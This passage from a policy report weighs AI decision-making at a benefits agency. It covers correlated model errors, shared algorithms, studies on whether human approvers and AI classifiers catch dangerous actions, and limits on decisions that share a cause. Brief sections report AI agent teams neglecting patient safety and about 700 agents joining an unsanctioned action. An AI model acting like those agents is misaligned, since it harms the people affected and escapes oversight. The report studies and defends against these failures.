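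For a single AI, *r* mostly reflects what the agency doesn't know before a release. Once the agency has chosen a model and a prompt, the AI either misreads a certain payslip format or it doesn't. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) asked small language models the same test questions 30 to 100 times. In twelve runs, each answer had its own random seed (the number that starts the model's random choices), and Ali found no sign that particular questions went right or wrong together from one repeat to the next. Questions did go right or wrong together in all three runs where the questions in a repeat shared a seed or a set of worked examples in the prompt.

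These were multiple-choice and maths questions, and the test could miss links among a handful of them. But the result suggests that the agency should pay attention to things that its decisions share and that staff sometimes change, such as the examples in a prompt.

The agency can estimate *r* from its own audits. Suppose auditors check 1,000 decisions under each of ten releases and find an average error rate of 1%. If the errors are independent, most releases should have between 4 and 16 errors. If *r* is 0.01, the standard deviation of the number of errors per release rises from about 3 to about 10, so one release could easily have 1 error and another 25. Ten releases may take years, so the agency can also compare groups of decisions that share a payslip format, a prompt or a data source. A group with far more errors than the others suggests a common cause.

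### When a second system checks the first

The agency might have two more AI systems check every denial. Here the relevant correlation is between two systems' errors on the same case, where before it was between one system's errors on different cases. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact formula for two checkers with miss rates p₁ and p₂:

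chance that both miss = p₁p₂ + r√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of wrong denials. One checker alone would let through 100 out of 1,000. With two, a wrong denial gets through only if both miss it. If their errors are independent, that happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so 10 get through. At a correlation of 0.5, it happens 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5% of the time, so 55 get through. If both checkers miss exactly the same denials, all 100 still get through.

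Gorbett and colleagues measured how often two models miss the same false claim. They asked 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, to judge whether claims from five datasets were true. Pairs of models both accepted about 13% of the false claims. The researchers also tested probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. Pairs of probes both accepted about 9%, but only because each probe was more accurate. The probes' errors were at least as strongly correlated as the models' errors.

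Choosing models from different families, such as those of rival developers, made little difference. With one kind of probe, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both checkers accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9% even though the correlation fell. This is because, under the formula, correlation accounts for only about half of the joint misses, and the rest depends on how often each checker is wrong.

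Measuring joint misses normally requires knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues found a partial way around this. The agency could ask each checker whether a claimant's income is above the threshold, and separately whether it is at or below it. Exactly one answer should be yes, so if both checkers say yes to both questions, they share an error. Counting these cases gives a minimum number of joint errors without anyone checking the payslips.

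In the researchers' tests, contradictions of this kind revealed 30% to 78% of the joint errors in written answers. They can't reveal the rest, where both checkers reject the true statement and accept the false one. A checker that always answers consistently could therefore pass this test while making many errors.

### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of models' mistakes. It uses the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

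| | 349 models | 71 models |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 42% | 60% |
| Same wrong answer if models picked at random | 13% | 33% |

Models were more likely to share wrong answers if they came from the same company, had the same underlying architecture or were similar in size. Accurate models also shared more of their wrong answers, even after the researchers accounted for those factors. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated link, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

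These percentages describe what happens when two models fail together. They don't measure how often that happens, so they aren't values of *r*. Models could also pick the same wrong answer without sharing any data or design, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others.

Models agree on wrong answers about law too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so on about 14% of the questions the vote missed a correct answer that some model had given.

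Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, directly measured the correlation between AI models' forecasting errors. GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave a probability for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that were settled between 2019 and 2025. Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. The models may have seen some of the outcomes in training, but the mean was still 0.78 after Spiro removed 154 questions where this seemed likely.

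Three forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, according to the formula for the effective number. The correlation probably overstates how alike the models are, because every error is measured against the same outcome. Two forecasters who knew nothing and always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors. The three models are also old, and all come from the most prominent developers.

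Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and scored each answer as right or wrong. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, the formula behind this estimate gives at most about 2.6 independent votes, however many similar models join the panel.

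When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Kohli estimated that ten people were worth between four and six independent votes on similar tasks, but the comparison is rough because the right answer was the majority view of 100 people.

Running agents separately doesn't guarantee that they act independently either. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR, an independent evaluator, found in August 2026 that about 700 supposedly isolated agents had joined one unsanctioned action.

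A less accurate checker can be the better choice if its errors are different enough. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.07 between a leading model and an open-weight one. Suppose the agency's main checker misses 10% of wrong denials, and that these correlations hold for denials too:

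| Second checker | It misses | Correlation with the main checker | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another leading model | 10% | 0.42 | 4.8% |
| An open-weight model | 20% | 0.07 | 2.8% |

The open-weight model misses twice as many wrong denials on its own, but the pair that includes it misses fewer. The model might also flag more correct denials by mistake, which would take up staff time. The agency should test the two checkers together on its own past cases rather than just pick the two with the best individual scores.

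### The dispute over shared algorithms

Correlated errors can also affect people who apply to several organisations that use the same algorithm. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) describe the main objections to it and reply to them.

One objection comes from a 2021 model by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who also co-wrote the reply. In it, two firms each hire one candidate, using either their own algorithm or a more accurate shared one. Each firm gains by choosing the shared algorithm, whatever the other does. Yet their hires can be worse on average than if each had used its own, because two independent judgements contain more information than one.

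Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman (2022) focus on the harm to job applicants. Someone whom one firm's algorithm underrates may still impress a firm that uses a different algorithm, but has no second chance if every firm uses the same one. Rishi Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) warn that systems that share only some components, such as training data or an underlying model, could also exclude the same people everywhere and reinforce existing social hierarchies.

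Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs limits how many people a shared algorithm can exclude. Suppose 100 candidates apply to 90 firms, and each firm hires one person. Ten people end up without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety. A candidate rejected by one firm can still be hired by another, even if all the firms rank candidates identically, because the runner-up at the first firm is the top remaining candidate at the next.

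A shared algorithm might still be more likely to exclude a whole social group, since one algorithm is more likely to be biased against the group than all ninety separate algorithms are. Hedden and Raghavan answer that people can miss out without being at the bottom of any ranking. For example, a candidate whom every firm ranks second can go without a job if each firm prefers someone different. Whether a shared algorithm or separate ones are riskier for a group therefore depends on how the algorithms are biased.

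They also suggest that discrimination may be easier to detect and correct when firms share an algorithm, because every outcome can be traced to one ranking. With ninety algorithms, the outcome depends on how their rankings interact and on the order in which firms hire.

They find the objection about information more convincing. In their simulations, firms with separate algorithms chose better candidates than firms that shared one algorithm of similar quality. A shared algorithm that pooled all the separate estimates did best, but they doubt that firms could always build one.

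Kim and colleagues simulated hiring using real CVs and job descriptions. In one simulation, up to 20 firms with the same vacancy each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, fewer than 1% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all 20 used the same model, 75% would get none, because every firm would interview the same quarter.

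In another simulation, 60 applicants competed for 30 jobs, so half of them went without a job no matter which models the firms used. The successful applicants did best when all the firms shared one model, because the same people received most of the offers and could choose the firm they liked best.

### Benefits have no fixed number of places

The argument about jobs doesn't apply to most benefits, because anyone who meets the conditions is entitled to payment. When the AI wrongly denies the fruit picker's claim, nobody else receives the money in her place.

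Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge limits to their argument. If every firm hired anyone who scored above a fixed threshold, a candidate would be more likely to find work when the firms used different algorithms. They object that this assumes more jobs exist when the algorithms differ, which is a fair reply about hiring but not about entitlements. They also give the example of film awards, where a shared ranking would probably leave more actors with none because one actor can win every award.

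Suppose the agency's 400,000 claimants all qualify for income support, housing aid and heating aid, and each programme wrongly refuses 1% of them. In one version, the programmes use separate systems with independent errors. In the other, they all use the same income figure from one AI, so anyone wrongly refused by one programme is refused by all three.

| | Independent errors | Same errors in all three |
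|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| People refused at least once | about 11,900 | 4,000 |
| People refused by all three | fewer than 1 | 4,000 |

The shared system makes the same number of wrongful refusals, but they fall on fewer people, each of whom loses all three benefits. A family that loses only its heating aid may be able to pay the bill from its income support, while a family that loses all three benefits may lose its home. If harm grows faster than the number of benefits lost, the shared system does more harm overall, and counting refusals programme by programme would not show this. The agency should therefore also count how many people its systems refuse for more than one benefit.

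Some public support has a fixed number of places. If a city has 500 flats for 3,000 applicants and wrongly refuses one of them, the flat goes to someone else, so a shared algorithm changes who gets a flat but not how many people do. The same is true of a grant fund that always spends its whole budget. For such programmes, the fixed-number argument works about as well as it does for hiring.

The argument about detection applies more easily to benefits. If one wrong income figure has caused three refusals, correcting it can fix all three, and a fault in the shared calculation needs only one fix for everyone. Separate systems could have three unrelated faults, each affecting too few people to attract attention. But a shared fault is easier to find and fix only if someone looks for it and is willing to fix it. Robodebt, for example, continued long after the first newspaper reports.

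Claimants also can't take their case to a rival agency. Their second chance is usually an appeal, which helps little if it relies on the same income figure, so the appeal should recalculate income from the payslips.

### Training models that fail on different people

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask whether one dataset can be used to train several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same person. They consider someone who applies to several lenders or employers and needs only one acceptance. The answer depends on why the models fail.

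Sometimes the data lacks the necessary information. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the agency's past claims came from seasonal fruit pickers. A random training sample of 1,000 claims has a 37% chance of containing none of theirs. Every model trained on such a sample may misjudge fruit pickers, however many the agency trains. The chance falls to 14% with 2,000 claims and to 0.7% with 5,000. Each tenfold reduction in the chance takes about 2,300 more claims. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no training method can avoid this need for extra data.

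In other cases, the data is adequate but the result depends on random choices during training, such as the starting values. Training again with new random choices may produce a model that judges the fruit picker correctly. Cohen and colleagues prove that this works for methods with a property called replicability, provided the method is accurate enough on the person concerned. A replicable method usually gives the same model from different samples of data if the random choices stay the same. Its errors therefore depend mainly on the random choices, so the agency can change those choices to get a model with different errors, even though it can't change the sample.

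Replicable methods need a lot of data, so Cohen and colleagues generally recommend splitting the data instead. If the agency trains three models on separate random samples, and each has a 10% chance of misjudging the fruit picker, the chance that all three misjudge her is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%. If it trains all three on one sample, the chance can be as high as 10%. Splitting the data gives each model fewer claims to learn from, so each may be less accurate on its own.

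To benefit from this, the agency would have to deny a claim only when all three models deny it. Under that rule, it would also approve more ineligible claims. If each model wrongly approves 1% of ineligible claims, and their errors are independent, about 3% would get at least one approval. The agency could instead send claims the models disagree on to caseworkers, but it would need enough caseworkers to review them.

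The proofs concern models that learn a yes-or-no answer from random samples. Most agencies would instead adapt a language model that a supplier has already trained on other data. If an agency splits its claims three ways and trains a version of that model on each part, all three versions may keep any blind spot the original had. Cohen and colleagues largely leave models with shared pretrained components to future work.

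## Whether human approval makes high-tier decisions safer

Most schemes require a person to approve high-tier decisions. Canada's directive, for example, requires a person to make the final decision on each case at its two highest levels. Approval prevents harm only if the approver notices wrong decisions and blocks them. An organisation can measure how often approvers do this, and some existing measurements are discouraging.

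### A trial with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes a trial of human approvals for coding agents. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, because only the text on the screen had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

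Anthropic compared their answers with those of auto mode's classifier, the AI model that approves or blocks actions in the user's place. The published totals imply this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | **937 (89%)** | **116** | **1,053** |

Together, the testers and the classifier would have blocked 943 commands, only six more than the classifier did alone.

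The testers also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline is called approval fatigue, in which people who see many similar requests stop paying attention to what they approve. If five approvers at the benefits agency shared its 2,000 daily claims, each would have 72 seconds per claim and would finish 50 claims in an hour.

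Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also reported becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect tiredness or haste more than growing trust in the AI. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval.

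Developers working on their own code might do better than the testers, who had no project to lose and may mostly have wanted to finish the session. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it benefits if customers accept fewer interruptions. The company didn't publish the trial's rate of false alarms, which matters because an approver who refused everything would catch every dangerous command. In an earlier Anthropic test on 10,000 real actions by its staff, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. The classifier missed 11% of the planted commands, compared with 17% of the 52 real cases in Anthropic's earlier test.

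These limits make the exact figures unreliable, but the gap is wide. If real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still catch less than half as many as the classifier. Weaker evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the harm.

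The trial doesn't show how often a caseworker would catch a wrongful denial. A trained caseworker may find a payslip easier to judge than a tester finds a line of code. After the trial, Anthropic still advised people to review high-stakes infrastructure changes themselves.

### Reviewing plans instead of single steps

In ordinary use of Claude Code, people reject 3% of requests to approve a single action, but 39% of whole plans the agent presents.

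One likely reason is that a plan gives the reviewer more to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that plans and previews of file changes contain the most information, while the prompts people see most often show just one raw command. A short command can also hide its effect, since someone who approves running a setup script authorises whatever code it contains. Plans also come up less often, so reviewing them is less likely to become a reflex.

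A plan resembles a rule decision because it determines many later steps. The contrast therefore suggests that the benefits agency should give its officials time to review the ten or so rule changes a year before it asks them to approve thousands of denials. A director could ask why the AI wants to average incomes and how that would affect people who work only in summer, while a caseworker approving one denial may see only the result of the averaging.

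But rejection rates don't show how often people catch dangerous proposals. Users may turn down a plan because they prefer a different design or have changed their minds, and most single commands are probably safe to approve. The trial planted dangerous commands but no dangerous plans, so it didn't measure how many bad plans people catch. Reviewing a rule also works only if the proposal describes the rule. The Cabinet committee that approved Robodebt reviewed a plan that didn't mention averaging.

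### Fraud findings in Michigan

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment insurance agency used a computer system called MiDAS to identify fraud and assess penalties. The system decided some cases alone and referred others to an investigator. A first state review found that 93% of the fraud findings it examined were wrong (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016). A member of Congress then called for a review of all the automated findings.

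*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives the results of the full review. The results cover people who received a fraud penalty and didn't appeal.

| How the agency reached the finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
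| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

Findings that involved an investigator were reversed about half as often as those that didn't. The investigators may explain some of that difference, but the agency hadn't assigned cases at random, so they may have received different kinds of cases. A reversal also didn't always mean that the person owed nothing, because in most reversed cases people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud.

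Even so, a process is a poor safeguard if 44% of its fraud findings are reversed on review. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), helps explain the reversals. By then, reviewers had checked 14,454 cases in which staff had some involvement and reversed 6,872. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a quarter and concluded that they had worked in weeks when they claimed benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this practice.

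This was nearly the same arithmetic as Robodebt's, and staff involvement in each case didn't stop it. The remaining reversals amount to about 13% of the cases reviewed, so without the averaging rule the staff's record might have looked tolerable. The 72% may overstate the number of innocent people, because the agency reversed these findings unless an employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often didn't. But the pattern fits the difference between case and rule decisions, since investigators who can correct a misread file will still repeat a mistake in the agency's own method in every file they handle.

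In August 2015 the agency stopped making fraud findings automatically and left them to trained staff. That ended the worse of the two processes, but it wouldn't have corrected the averaging.

### Green's objection to oversight policies

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, argues that governments rely on human oversight without evidence that it works. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 policies and finds that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required. It also finds that assuming they can makes it easier for a government to adopt a faulty algorithm, since an official can point to the person who checks it.

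The second flaw means that approval can do harm even when the approver never blocks a correct decision. Suppose the benefits agency would refuse to buy an AI that wrongly denies 5% of claims, but accepts it after the supplier promises that a caseworker will approve every denial. If the caseworkers catch one in ten of those errors, 4.5% of claims still end in a wrongful denial. Without the promise, the agency would have refused the AI and avoided these errors. The arrangement also shifts blame to the caseworkers, who didn't choose the system and can't change it.

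Green would shift the main responsibility to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and present evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review and approve the agency's case. Evidence about approvers is hard to collect before a system is running, though an agency can run tests on old files. Green's argument puts the burden of proof on whoever relies on approval as a safeguard, but it doesn't show that approval always fails.

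### What an approver needs

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, reaches a similar conclusion but gives more attention to improving the review. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) explains which conditions make oversight effective. A self-assessment tool from May 2026, EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, turns many of them into controls that an organisation can tick off. Four of the conditions are easy to apply to the benefits agency:

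| Condition | What the EDPS recommends | How it could fail at the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A maximum workload per shift, with no other tasks during review | Each approver gets 400 claims a day |
| Competence | Knowledge of the field, and training that includes past failures of the system | The approver doesn't know how to treat seasonal wages |
| Information | The reasons and evidence behind each decision, with a confidence score | The screen shows an average income but no payslips |
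| Power to refuse | A stated right to override decisions and to halt the whole system without reprisal | A manager questions every refusal and no approvals |

An approver's right to halt the system matters most when the system repeats an error. An approver who notices the same payslip mistake in three files can fix those three, but only halting the system protects claimants whose files went to other approvers.

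Staff may lack these conditions even where the rules give them full authority. In Poland, advisers at public employment offices could override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, but according to the EDPS, they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. The EDPS adds that approvers need the right intentions, which depend partly on their employer's targets. Many Robodebt staff processed debt notices without proper review because management rewarded volume.

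More information doesn't always help. In a study of 220 clinicians that the EDPS describes, participants chose antidepressant treatments less accurately when they saw a wrong AI recommendation with a simple, limited explanation. Where there is time, approvers can record their own judgement before seeing the AI's. A caseworker who has already calculated the fruit picker's income is more likely to notice that the AI's figure is different.

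For decisions with serious effects, the EDPS also recommends that two people judge the case independently. This helps if both are alert, but if each catches 5% of errors, as the testers did late in their sessions, and their misses are unrelated, the pair catches less than 10%.

Good support can make human reviewers faster and more accurate. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that pointed reviewers to the relevant passages as they checked whether a court may rule against a debtor who hasn't responded to a lawsuit. Accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, and the time they spent on each legal requirement fell by more than 25%. The reviewers verified a list of specific requirements, which is a narrower job than deciding whether a whole file looks acceptable. The benefits agency could divide its approvals in the same way, by asking whether the payslips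 cover the right months and whether the earnings are regular.

The EDPS warns against using human approval to compensate for a bad system. If an automated system needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, the EDPS advises in its checklist that the design be fixed before the system goes into production.

### Replacing the approver with other AI agents

Replacing the agency's approvers with AI reviewers would carry two risks, even though the classifier did so much better than the testers. The reviewers can miss the same errors as the system they check, and they may overlook dangers when they work as a team. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that agents in a team often neglected dangers that the same model would have dealt with when working alone.

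In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. Their instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight coders. They ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models.

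With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, programs built by teams caught sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than programs built by one agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most about 5 for the remaining two. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's record in one kind of team is therefore a poor predictor of its behavior in another.

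Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others when several could act. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to discover that it missed patients, and to try to fix it once they knew. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the difference between teams and single agents. The link was weaker for the news recommender.

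Several familiar remedies didn't work reliably:

- having agents review each other's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems
- giving all nine agents a group chat
- telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety
- requiring coders to report safety concerns to the manager

The most reliable remedy was to make one agent the safety lead, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it, and to have the manager write a safety specification before dividing the work. The lead made testing and repair more likely, and the specification seems to have made the agents more cautious in their own parts. Even with both measures, the gap closed only partly for one model on the news task.

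At the benefits agency, one agent might read payslips, another calculate income and a third draft the denial. Each could do its part correctly without any of them checking whether averaging income suits a seasonal worker such as a fruit picker. A reviewer at each step might miss the problem too. One reviewer, human or AI, should test complete decisions and have the authority to stop them.

The study is limited to Claude models, and its teams built software and wrote consulting proposals instead of approving benefit claims. It also doesn't conflict with Anthropic's trial, because auto mode's classifier does none of the work it checks and only decides whether an action may go ahead.

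### How to test an approver

The agency doesn't have to guess whether approval works. Airports already test the people who screen luggage by projecting images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments and telling them afterwards what they missed. The EDPS suggests similar exercises for people who oversee automated decisions. For denials, a test could work like this:

1. Take old claims with known outcomes and alter each to create a wrongful denial, for example by misreading a payslip or averaging seasonal wages.
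2. Put them into the approvers' normal queue. Tell staff that tests happen but not when, and make sure that no planted denial can reach a claimant.
3. Vary the number of claims each approver handles in a day.
4. Record how many planted errors they catch, how many correct decisions they block, and how long they take.
5. Run an automatic check on the same files and count the errors that only one of the two catches.

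With 100 planted errors, a measured catch rate of 50% could be off by about 10 percentage points in either direction, and with 400 it could be off by about 5. The agency should spread the planted errors over several weeks, because frequent errors may make approvers more alert than usual. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked more when its instructions gave a higher error rate. It caught a third of the planted errors in financial drafts with one lookup and all of them with nine. An automatic check therefore also needs testing at the level of checking the agency will pay for.

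With invented results, the comparison might look like this:

| Claims per approver per day | Caught by the approver | Caught by the automatic check | Caught by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 70% | 60% | 85% |
| 100 | 45% | 60% | 75% |
| 400 | 12% | 60% | 63% |

Approvers add 25 percentage points to the automatic check's catch rate at the lightest workload and 3 at the heaviest. Suppose the AI makes 20 errors a day in 2,000 claims and the agency has five approvers. If they review every claim, they catch an average of 0.6 errors a day that the automatic check would miss. If they review a random 200 at the lightest workload, those files contain only two errors on average and the approvers catch 0.5 extra, so a lighter workload alone doesn't help here. But if the agency can pick 200 files that contain half the errors, the approvers catch 2.5 extra.

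Reviewers shouldn't look only at files that an AI has flagged. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of US food benefits. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, reviewing only flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to the payment-error target. Adding ordinary review raised that number to 25, because staff could also find errors in unflagged cases. These results depend on assumptions about how often reviewers correct an error, which a planted-error test would measure.

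The planted errors should include missing information. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so some systems may have flagged much that was correct.

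Omissions are especially dangerous in rule decisions, as the Robodebt proposal showed. The agency could test its directors by giving them old proposals with the legal advice or the description of the method removed. Ten real proposals a year are too few to measure how often directors notice an omission, but the altered ones could at least reveal a serious weakness. A required list of contents would make omissions easier to notice.

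### When a person should decide anyway

A test of this kind measures accuracy, but there are other reasons to have a person decide. A claimant may be entitled to an explanation from someone who can change the outcome, and the public may want an official to answer for a new fraud threshold. These reasons can justify a human decision even if the official catches fewer errors than an automatic check.

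The automatic check can often examine a proposed denial first, and a caseworker can then decide after seeing the result. In Anthropic's trial, human approval would not have reduced safety if the classifier had still been able to block actions. The agency would need a similar rule, requiring a caseworker who disagrees with a block to give reasons or ask a second person. Otherwise, tired caseworkers could approve errors that the check had already found.

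If the agency keeps an approver for accountability, it should record that reason and not count the approval as a reduction in risk. If a denial is too risky for the AI to make alone, sign-off from an approver with a 12% catch rate doesn't make it safe. The agency would still need a better check, a smaller release or a way to repair mistakes quickly.

Accountability also depends on the approver's authority and workload. The EDPS refers to the anthropologist Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the system. The official who adopted income averaging should answer for it, not a caseworker who has no power to reject it. A heavy workload undermines accountability as well as accuracy, because a caseworker who had 72 seconds to approve the fruit picker's denial could hardly explain it at her appeal.

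## Setting autonomy levels and limits on total effects

Suppose on an ordinary day the benefits agency's AI answers 3,000 questions, approves 1,500 claims and denies 500. It sometimes proposes a new fraud threshold, and it looks for old records to delete. The table gives each decision a level on Feng and colleagues' scale. All the figures are illustrative.

| | Answer a question | Approve a claim | Deny a claim | Change the fraud threshold | Delete old records |
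|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | 1 household | 1 household | 1 household | 400,000 claimants | 50,000 former claimants per batch |
| Severity | Usually slight | Slight, though the claimant may have to repay | Grave if the rent depends on it | Grave for anyone whose payments wrongly stop | Grave for the few who need the file for an appeal |
| Reversibility | Send a correction | Stop payments at once, recover past ones slowly | Pay arrears within eight weeks | Minutes for the setting, weeks for the payments | None after deletion |
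| Error rate | 2% | 1% | 1% | Unknown, with ten changes a year | Untested |
| Common cause | Help pages | Income calculation | Income calculation | The threshold itself | The rule for when a file is old |
| Level for one decision | 5, observer | 5, observer | 4, approver | 2, collaborator | 4, approver |
| Level with totals counted | 4 for deadlines and conditions, otherwise 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Main control | Approved wording and a weekly sample | Sampled review and a daily cap on new payments | Automatic check, then a caseworker, with a limit per common cause | Staged release, and no permission to save the setting | Twelve months in an archive before an official confirms |

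A single very bad rating can lower the AI's autonomy level, whatever the other ratings are. A denial affects only one household, but that household can lose its home, so a caseworker approves each denial. With five approvers, each reviews 100 denials a day, few enough to catch some errors that the automatic check misses. The AI can approve claims alone because a wrong approval costs the agency money before it does the claimant any harm.

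The AI has more autonomy over deleting files than over setting fraud thresholds, even though deletion is irreversible and an official can restore a threshold in minutes. This is because the AI first moves the files to an archive, and staff can move them back for twelve months. Setting a fraud threshold is also partly a policy choice. An official makes that choice, and the AI calculates which thresholds would fit it.

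### How totals change the level for some answers

A wrong answer to one question usually does little harm, and a second message can correct it. But suppose the AI answers 3,000 questions a day, one in ten is about the deadline for a new form, and the AI takes the date from an outdated help page. It then gives 300 wrong answers a day, and after 20 working days 6,000 people have the wrong date. If a quarter of them miss the deadline and lose their payments, staff who can reopen 500 claims a week need three weeks to reopen all 1,500.

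Counting the total therefore moves answers about deadlines and conditions for payment from level 5 to level 4. A caseworker who had to approve 300 nearly identical replies a day would soon stop reading them, so it makes more sense for an official to approve the wording once and give it an expiry date. Until then, the AI can reuse the wording without further approval. Other answers stay at level 5.

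### Limits on decisions that share a cause

Bank regulators treat connected borrowers as one exposure, and the agency can do the same with denials that rely on the same model version, prompt, rule or data source. Its software records these items for every denial and keeps a running count of the denials that rely on each item. A single denial can count toward several limits.

The number of claims that staff can repair in time suggests how high each limit should be:

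limit = claims reopened per week × (weeks before serious harm − weeks to detection)

With 500 claims a week, eight weeks before an eviction can begin and two weeks to detection, the limit is 500 × (8 − 2) = 3,000 denials. This allows for the worst case, in which every denial that shares the cause is wrong. At 500 denials a day, the AI reaches the limit for its model version in six working days. Staff then have four working days left in the two weeks to review a sample, and the AI issues no more denials until they finish.

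A rare payslip format might account for only ten denials a day and take more than a year to reach 3,000. The limit therefore also needs a maximum time between reviews, such as three months, even if the count is low.

A rate limit instead caps how many decisions the AI can make in a given period. If the AI may issue at most 700 denials a day, a fault that makes it deny every claim can't use up the aggregate limit in a day and a half. But a rate limit resets each morning, so on its own it would allow 700 wrong denials every day.

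A case at HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, shows how much speed matters, although people made the decisions. In 2025, HMRC used travel data to look for Child Benefit claimants who had moved abroad, and staff suspended payments as soon as they opened an enquiry. Figures in the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) show about 2,000 new enquiries in the first seven weeks and more than 21,000 in the next six. HMRC later confirmed that 59% of the 23,794 people whose payments it had suspended were eligible. If it had held the pace at 300 a week, it would have opened about 1,800 enquiries in those six weeks. When HMRC restarted in March 2026, it capped new cases at 50 a week, then raised the cap to 100.

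### How many decisions to check

Sampled review means that staff examine a random selection of decisions in full. If 1% of denials are wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen denials are all right is 0.99^n. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, that figure has to be 5% or less:

0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

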